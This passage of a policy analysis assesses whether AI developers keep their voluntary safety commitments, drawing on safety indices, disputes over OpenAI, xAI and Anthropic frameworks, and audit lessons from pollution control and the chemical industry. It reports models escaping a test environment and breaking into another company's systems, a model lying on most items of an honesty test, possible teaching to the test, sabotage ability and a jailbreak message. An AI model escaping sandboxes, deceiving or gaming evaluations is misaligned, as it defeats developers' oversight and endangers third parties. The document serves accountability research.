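The two assessments agree more closely on red-teaming. The White House text named self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself, as a risk to test for. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. Those tests may be a sensible substitute, but only if they would reliably detect a model that can copy itself. Wang and colleagues gave only OpenAI and Anthropic the point for covering all the named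 risks.

### Expert grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses expert judgment to try to distinguish thorough safety tests from token ones, which yes-or-no indicators cannot do. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, outside test results and a survey of the companies. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in six areas, covering 37 indicators, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

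Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta a D+. Of the eight companies also graded in winter 2025, four got a lower grade this time, three kept the same grade and only Meta improved. The institute had added indicators on military use and serious safety incidents, and one expert was new, so small changes may mean little, but xAI's fall from a D to an F is harder to dismiss.

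Reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was breaking down before governments had built a lasting replacement. The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above a D+.

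The experts could mark a company down when its practice undercut its policy. They considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what someone may say about the company. xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its risk thresholds to its release decisions, so reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after the model had been in broad use inside the company for a period. Testing this late can satisfy a promise to test before public release, but it does not protect against dangers that arise during the earlier internal use.

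The three Chinese companies did poorly. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, received a D- with a score of 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud a D- with 0.87. DeepSeek failed with 0.47. None of them had published a safety framework, and neither had France's Mistral, which came last with 0.33. Z.ai and Mistral broke the letter of their Seoul commitments as well as the spirit, because both had promised to publish a framework by early 2025. More than a year after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute found none.

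The institute briefed its reviewers on Chinese regulation, because companies there make fewer voluntary promises and respond more to official standards and draft rules. It says it is not obvious whether a company is more likely to keep a voluntary promise or to follow an official standard or draft rule. A Chinese company may therefore get a low grade partly because it reports to regulators and has less reason to publish its own policy. This does not excuse Z.ai from the promise it made in Seoul.

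Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Mistral did not. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral said the grading framework did not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, whereas several of the higher-ranked companies keep theirs closed. The objection is partly reasonable, since a company cannot monitor a model running on somebody else's computer. But the three Chinese companies also release open models, and all scored higher than Mistral.

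The institute also has its own policy views, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company completed the institute's survey. A company can lose marks on both without breaking a promise. With equal weights, however, these two indicators would make up only about 3% of the overall grade, too little to explain the large differences between companies.

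### Transparency scores

Scores and grades depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how much 13 companies disclose. Its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power behind a company's main model, the model's properties and risks, and what happens once people use it. Companies could submit their own reports, and the researchers compiled the information for the six that did not, including Anthropic.

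The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Alibaba and DeepSeek, the first Chinese companies in the index, were in a middle group with Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. That group averaged 36.

The overall average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before this fall. Neither change reflects companies' conduct alone, because the researchers also changed their methods. In 2024, they began asking companies to write reports, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators as a result. In 2025, they rewrote many indicators and assessed a different set of companies. Still, some companies did disclose less about the same things. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

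Asking companies for information can evidently make them publish more, at least for a while. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large frontier developers cluster in the middle of the rankings because they want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a very high one. If that is right, public rankings may stop the worst secrecy without making any company especially open.

### Where the studies disagree

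The table compares the results for ten companies. The transparency column shows each company's group and, for IBM and xAI, the score out of 100.

| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Expert safety grade, July 2026 | Transparency group, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) | Middle |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.28) | Middle |
| Google | 76.7% | C (2.01) | Middle |
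| Meta | 66.7% | D+ (1.32) | Middle |
| IBM | 53.3% | Not graded | Top (95) |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D- (0.88) | Not scored |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | D- (0.87) | Middle |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) | Bottom (14) |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F (0.47) | Middle |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F (0.33) | Bottom |

The studies rank the four big American developers in largely the same order but differ on how good they are. OpenAI met 83.3% of the White House indicators but later received a C from the experts. Some of its conduct may have changed in the 17 months between the two cut-off dates, but the studies also used different standards. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that a company had taken a constructive step, while the experts judged whether its precautions were adequate for the danger.

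IBM was by far the most transparent company but met only about half of the White House indicators. A company can be very open about its training data and still publish little about insider threats or red-teaming. Similarly, DeepSeek was more transparent than xAI or Mistral but still failed on safety.

The expert grades are more relevant for judging whether companies serve a promise's purpose, but they are harder to reproduce because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and each expert weighs the evidence differently. A checklist is easier for others to repeat and for a company to game. xAI and Mistral did badly on both safety and transparency, so their poor results are less likely to come from one study's method.

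### Whether safety frameworks change conduct

A company can score well for having a detailed safety framework without the framework ever affecting a release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the frameworks' effectiveness "uncertain". More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, gave guidance on the report. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, but outsiders have done little to assess whether companies comply with them. Most of the frameworks are new, companies disclose little, and no standardised external audits exist.

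Some evidence suggests that frameworks affect what companies do. In 2025, several developers, including Anthropic, announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a dangerous threshold, and strengthened their safeguards as a precaution.

But the public knows about these cases because the companies announced them. An auditor with access to internal test results could look for warnings that a developer had explained away, but would need a clear threshold to compare the results with. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits that aviation and nuclear power use.

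## Case records: disputed releases and rewritten safety frameworks

Until independent auditors can see internal test results, outsiders learn about possible breaches mainly when a launch seems to contradict a published promise, and they then argue with the company about what the promise meant. Four such disputes between 2024 and 2026 involved most of the leading American developers. Critics could show a breach more easily when the promise was more exact.

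### Testing by the British government

In November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told an international summit that governments and AI companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to test new models together before release. Nobody published the text of the agreement, but press coverage named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies.

In 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, access to a model before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, repeated the report in its newsletter and concluded that people should not trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter described as the most powerful public language model, without giving the institute time to test it.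 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson said an American company should only have to comply with American regulations. People at other companies worried about delays and leaks of trade secrets.

Some readers of the newsletter doubted that the companies had promised anything. One suspected that Politico had garbled the story, and another that the companies had agreed only to take part in a session on safety testing at the summit. One defender of the newsletter pointed out that none of the companies had denied making a commitment when reporters asked. The defender concluded only that the companies had probably broken the spirit of a handshake agreement, not any specific written promise. That seems right if there was an agreement at all. Without a text, neither critics nor the companies could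 show whether the terms of any agreement had been kept.

The companies later did much of what Sunak had described. Hersey (2025) reports in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that by September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were sharing models with American and British testing bodies, though no regulation required it. Hersey saw this partly as an attempt to avoid strict rules. The access was still useful. When the British institute tested an OpenAI coding model before its release in February 2026, its staff took only about ten hours to find a single message that could bypass the model's safeguards on many harmful requests.

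### OpenAI's coding model and the missing safeguards

That model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the subject of a more detailed dispute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and lists the risks and required safeguards for each in a table. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The safeguards listed for that level include, without further condition, protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in "large-scale internal deployment".

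The risk description beside it does mention one. It says a model could defeat OpenAI's controls if it had strong cyber skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Such a model might escape a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. The introduction to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI was activating the associated safeguards. Much later, the card says that OpenAI reviewed the model's internal activity only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. A note adds that OpenAI had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. OpenAI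 said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence that this model did.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said it was confident it had complied and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group that oversees the framework, had confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

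The framework partly supports each side. In OpenAI's favour, the table calls its safeguards "risk-specific", so a reader might expect them to address the risk described beside them, and the only misalignment risk in that row involves autonomy. But a separate table already proposes a misalignment report for any model with long-range autonomy that reaches High in any area. If the cyber safeguards also depended on autonomy, listing them separately would add little.

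The framework also gave OpenAI a way to make its argument without changing the rule. It lists a model's lack of autonomous capability among the claims OpenAI can use to show that it has guarded against misalignment. OpenAI could have made that claim in a safeguards report, with the evidence. Instead, it used the claim to explain why the requirement did not apply.

This matters because the evidence was mixed. OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security firm. But OpenAI itself described results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found little covert deception but greater skill at sabotage when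 testers asked for it. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do.

OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. It also could not reliably measure the model's autonomy, but in that case it assumed that the model lacked it. Assuming High cyber capability required safeguards against misuse, which OpenAI had spent months preparing and had red-teamed for 3,526 hours. Assuming autonomy would have required protections that OpenAI did not yet have. Commercial pressure could explain the difference, but so could an honest belief that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous.

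OpenAI weakened its case by publishing its interpretation of the disputed sentence on launch day. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could have amended the sentence before the launch. Its claim that the sentence is ambiguous does have a little independent support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary written in April 2025, ten months before the launch, took the stricter view of the cyber safeguards but added "probably".

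The stricter reading fits the text better, so OpenAI probably broke its framework as written. Whether it also defeated the framework's purpose depends on how autonomous the model was, which nobody could measure well.

The argument resumed in July 2026, after two more capable OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Johnston said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. A model escaping from a sandbox was the danger the disputed sentence described, but the incident does not settle the February dispute, because it involved different models and a test environment may not count as large-scale internal deployment. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the training and test runs in which models used tools, and it extended the monitoring to those runs.

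### Google's update and xAI's honesty limit

The promise at issue in Google's Deep Think dispute was less precise. Gallagher quotes Google's framework as calling for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Deep Think's jump in benchmark score seems material, though skill at abstract puzzles does not show that a model has become dangerous.

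The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, but the quoted promise is to carry them out. The additional evaluations that Google eventually mentioned could therefore meet the letter of that promise if they covered the dangers in its framework. The older model's evaluations would not be enough if Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

OpenAI's framework would not have made such a dispute much easier to resolve. It covers updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" and leaves ambiguous cases to OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group.

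xAI made a much more exact promise. According to Gallagher, its August 2025 framework barred the deployment of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The framework was itself six months late under the Seoul commitments, since the version xAI had published in February consisted largely of placeholders. One week after publishing the finished version, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

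If the limit was as Gallagher describes it, xAI broke the letter of its own rule within a week. The company defended itself by appealing to the rule's purpose, presumably because it thought honesty matters more in conversation than in programming. This does not help xAI much, because a coding model can change files and run commands with little supervision, and its user depends on an honest account of what it did. Gallagher similarly says the risk of losing control is arguably greater when models act on their own.

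xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. The company may have made the model more honest in order to comply, which is how such a rule should work. It may also have trained the model to do well on this particular test. The score is compatible with either explanation, and a limit that permits lying in almost half of the test cases is not very demanding.

### How watchdogs choose their cases

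The Midas Project, which looks for violations, brought all three of the later disputes to public attention. Gallagher reports a "consistent pattern" in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. That describes the cases the group found, but Gallagher does not say how many launches the group examined or how many raised no concern. Three disputed releases out of ten would be much more alarming than three out of a hundred. The group would also have no way to count a model that a company quietly held back because of its framework.

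Watchdogs also miss breaches, because they can only catch a company that publishes both a promise and enough information to check whether it was kept. Much of the evidence against OpenAI came from its own system card. DeepSeek and Mistral had published no framework, so nobody could accuse them of breaking one. A count of disputes would therefore make the more open companies look worse. These cases show that companies have launched models based on disputed interpretations of their own rules, with no outside body to settle the dispute first, but we can't tell from them how often this happens or which company does it most.

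### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A company can avoid such disputes by changing what it promises. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to put a specified safeguard in place or pause development if a model reached a certain dangerous capability. Gallagher calls this the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

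Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky was more concerned that the pledge put pressure on Anthropic's judgment. If Kaplan's reason was the main one, Anthropic should be willing to restore the pledge once a law or agreement binds its rivals. If Karnofsky's was, the company should now report dangerous capabilities more readily, because doing so no longer commits it to stopping.

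Anthropic did not break the letter of its policy by replacing it openly. The Seoul commitments are more of a problem because, like the old policy, they ruled out developing a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below the company's threshold. Anthropic could answer that their wording allows changes of approach, but this argument may be weak, since permission to adjust the approach is hard to read as permission to abandon the outcome.

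Whether the change also violated the policy's spirit depends on what the pledge did in practice. If Anthropic would never have paused alone, the pledge mostly gave outsiders false confidence, and removing it was more honest. But if the pledge led executives to delay some releases or prepare safeguards earlier, removing it took away real protection. Karnofsky's account suggests that the pledge affected behaviour inside the company, for both better and worse.

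### Separate documents for the law

Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, suggesting that the law would make every company explain how it assesses and reduces risks. The document that the law required Anthropic to follow was vague, and the company's detailed promises were now voluntary. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the compliance framework, because the framework was easy to satisfy.

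There is a reasonable case for having two documents, since keeping the legal minimum separate could let Anthropic go further in its voluntary policy without its lawyers objecting. But Anthropic weakened the voluntary policy soon afterwards, so the separation did not preserve its most demanding promise.

OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU's code of practice. The company says it will also keep using its Preparedness Framework, including where its practices go beyond the law. The two frameworks define the upper levels of cyber capability almost identically but attach different consequences to them.

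| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls, safeguards against misuse, and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | OpenAI chooses safeguards suited to the model and its use |
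| Model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt; OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

OpenAI's legal document covers harmful manipulation, whereas the 2025 Preparedness Framework left out persuasion, and it rules out deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable. But it leaves far more to the company's judgment than the framework does once a model becomes dangerous. It may also change how California law applies to a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the sentence about misalignment safeguards is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI no longer presents as its framework under that law. The state could still pursue a false statement about compliance, but failing to follow that sentence might not itself be a violation.

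### What OpenAI tightened and loosened

OpenAI had already rewritten its Preparedness Framework once before it divided its promises between two documents. It called the original, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a "living document", so it was open about its plans to revise it. In April 2025, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as more focused, with stronger requirements for reducing severe risks.

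That was partly true. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critic's comparison of the versions, found that the biological and chemical thresholds had become stronger and the cyber thresholds were essentially unchanged. The new framework also had a separate category for AI self-improvement. But OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that much of the information needed to study nuclear weapons is classified.

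The new version also allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm what the rival had done, find that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival. These conditions make the clause narrower than a general permission to match competitors, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If a rival's release has already raised the overall risk, the risk added by almost any single change can look small by comparison.

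A less conspicuous revision contributed to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The 2023 framework tracked model autonomy as a separate category. The 2025 version moved long-range autonomy to the research list because OpenAI thought it did not yet understand the threat well enough for a formal category. Ten months later, the company said safeguards were unnecessary because the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it still had no robust way to measure. Nothing suggests that OpenAI planned this, but under its reading of the framework, the revision left an important safeguard dependent on a capability for which it had set no threshold.

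Google's revisions also weakened its most demanding promise, a pledge to pause. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers faulted Google DeepMind and three other companies for retreating from that pledge. Revision can improve a framework, as OpenAI's stricter biological thresholds show. But when four competitors all retreat from the same promise, commercial pressure is a more likely explanation than each company separately discovering that the promise was badly designed.

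### When companies slowed down

OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level was tested in the summer of 2026. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

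*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, after the July incident, several safety advocates argued that OpenAI's models appeared to have crossed the Critical threshold. Johnston thought a plain reading supported them but noted that the flaws the models exploited might not have covered every level of severity. That doubt affects only one of the two ways to reach Critical. The other would depend on whether the attack was new and the target well defended. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

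On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company's previous models, including one of those involved in the July incident, had been at the High level. It also said that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the incident. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model to the public two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber activity.

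OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for the latest models the company intended to deploy. But some Astra training and testing continued under the new controls. Whether this met the letter of the framework depends on when OpenAI finished specifying its safeguards, because the framework requires a halt only until then. A company can therefore resume sooner by specifying its safeguards quickly, although the framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

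OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, eleven days after concluding that Astra might have reached that level, it still described the update as future work, so the hardest part of its policy was unfinished when the company needed it.

Even so, OpenAI reported that the slowdown still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in mid-August, with a significant number of other jobs waiting for more secure systems. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. That November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was still pausing training or holding back models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A company concerned only with the wording of its framework could have done less. But the most burdensome measures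 followed a serious public failure, so they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do without one.

OpenAI also changed its position on regulation. In September 2026, it called for mandatory national safety requirements, including testing standards, independent audits and incident reporting, and dropped its opposition to four California bills. The governor signed two of them the next day. This was a bigger concession than a general statement of support, because OpenAI had been opposing these specific bills. It may also have been good business, since a law that binds every developer removes much of the disadvantage of being careful alone, and a large company can afford audits more easily than a small one. The public can benefit from the rules whatever OpenAI's motive, but its support for them does not show how it will behave when one of them delays a release.

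In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it harder to explain as a response to a scandal. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

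Anthropic paused voluntarily nine months after dropping its pledge to pause. This counts against the prediction that commercial pressure will always prevail and supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a rigid rule. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it chooses, and outsiders can no longer cite the pledge to criticise it for resuming too soon.

The six-week delay probably did little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay. But the estimate is a poor guide to whether the delay served its stated purpose. The delay could be worthwhile if Anthropic used it to fix serious weaknesses before training a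 more capable model, but outsiders would need to see what it fixed to judge that.

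## Experiments and history from other industries

Outsiders could judge what Anthropic fixed during its delay if an independent inspector reported honestly on the work. Inspectors' honesty depends a great deal on who hires them, and other industries have far more experience with this than AI companies do.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an outside environmental audit every year. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. To limit this conflict of interest, the rules barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence for a false report. But a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300,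 less than the measurements usually cost, so auditors were probably not taking all of them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with the regulator. They picked about half of 473 factories at random and left the rest under the old rules. Since only chance separated the two groups, any large difference between them afterwards probably came from the new arrangement, which had four parts:

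- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

Under the old rules, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The new arrangement cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution when the factory was not paying them, so better auditors can't explain the result.

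The readings for airborne particles show how the auditors had been cheating. The table gives the share of readings that fell just inside the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New arrangement | 39% | 14% |

The repeat readings showed no cluster like the one in the first row, and under the old rules 59% of them were over the limit. This suggests that the cluster did not come from factories cleaning up exactly as much as the law demanded. The table also shows that the new arrangement reduced false reporting but did not end it. AI test results can raise similar doubts. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored just inside xAI's honesty limit, and an outside tester with fresh questions could help settle whether that score is accurate.

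Pollution fell too, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the regulator's penalties, since honest reports changed what factories did mainly where a serious penalty was likely. When a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time. When the excess was less than half the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

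The researchers introduced the four parts together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Auditors' reported readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

The problem very likely carries over to AI. A firm paid to test models has the same reason to please its clients, and losing one may hurt it more because only a handful of companies train frontier models. The audited party hired the auditor in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of.

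Gujarat's remedy is harder to apply to AI. Random assignment needs a pool of competent auditors, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, far more than the number of organisations that can test a frontier model well. Repeat checks need a method that two honest people would apply in the same way. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant and a standard procedure for measuring it, whereas tests for dangerous AI capabilities leave much more to the tester's judgment. Repeat checks are easier for AI in one respect, because a second tester can examine exactly the same model, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day.

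### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

Companies sometimes promise to police themselves to avoid outside regulation. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14% of the American public had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. The industry's main American trade association responded with a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

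The programme had over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For example, it required "ongoing reduction of wastes". King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this requirement by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled any of them for falling short. AI safety frameworks leave developers similar freedom.

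Researchers have trouble measuring the effect of a voluntary programme because companies choose whether to join. A programme that does nothing will look effective if clean companies join to advertise their record, and harmful if dirty companies join to avoid scrutiny.

King and Lenox followed about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, to account for differences they could not observe. In this comparison, the gap between members and non-members was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study found no sign that the programme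 reduced members' pollution, but it is not firm evidence that the programme increased it.

The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half in those years. A member of Responsible Care could therefore have reported impressive progress and credited the programme, even though companies outside it were improving at least as fast. Similarly, an AI company's list of improvements since it signed a pledge doesn't show that the pledge caused them, and there are so few frontier developers that hardly any outside the pledges are available for comparison.

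Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that joining cut a plant's likelihood of an accident by 69%. To account for companies choosing whether to join, they used regulatory pressure on pollution, which they assumed pushed companies to join but had no effect of its own on accidents. The estimate is wrong if that pressure also made managers more careful about safety. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, also found a reduction, but one less than a quarter as large.

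Explosions destroy a chemical company's equipment and injure its staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. This may be why the programme reduced accidents but not emissions. Voluntary AI safety work could well follow the same pattern, reducing harm to the companies but not to other people.

### Adding outside certification

The trade association added peer review in 1996, but it did not work well. When a campaign group called member plants in 1998, only 25% were willing and able to share information that the programme required them to make public, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). From 2005, members had to get certification from an independent auditor.

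*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect of certification on emissions in data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants, which removes constant differences between the groups, and adjusted for the reasons companies join. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar comparison and found no significant effect on accidents.

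This doesn't necessarily contradict the result from Gujarat, because the auditors were checking different things. In Gujarat they measured pollution. Responsible Care's auditors certified that a company had a management system for setting and reviewing its goals, and the standard set no limit on how much it could pollute, according to the earlier draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so certification may have had little left to add.

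Management audits can be useful. The same draft describes two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard under which auditors also certify management systems, in which certified plants reduced pollution more than others. But the record of Responsible Care suggests that an AI auditor who confirms only that a developer has a safety framework, a committee and a schedule of tests could certify a company whose models are dangerous. This kind of audit is also the easiest to do while the science of testing is unsettled, so companies and governments may be tempted to stop there.

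A weak programme can still help its members. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company also harmed others, and that this harm decreased after the industry set up Responsible Care. Taken with the emissions results, this suggests that the programme protected the industry's reputation more than it protected its neighbours. AI companies also share a reputation, so they could gain from a joint pledge even if it changed little.

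Studies of a single programme cannot show which features make programmes effective. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that those with more rigorous governance did more to improve members' environmental performance. Combining studies does not remove self-selection, because the result still depends on how well each original study dealt with it, and conscientious companies may prefer strict programmes. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports an earlier analysis by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides of more than 30,000 firms, in which participants did worse than non-participants.

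In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King summarises the research as finding that effective self-regulation programmes have both outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and clear, impartial checks on compliance. This should apply at least as strongly to AI, because customers and neighbours can't see a dangerous capability as they can see factory smoke. By that standard, the White House commitments of 2023 were weak, because nobody monitored compliance.

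### Volkswagen's emissions tests

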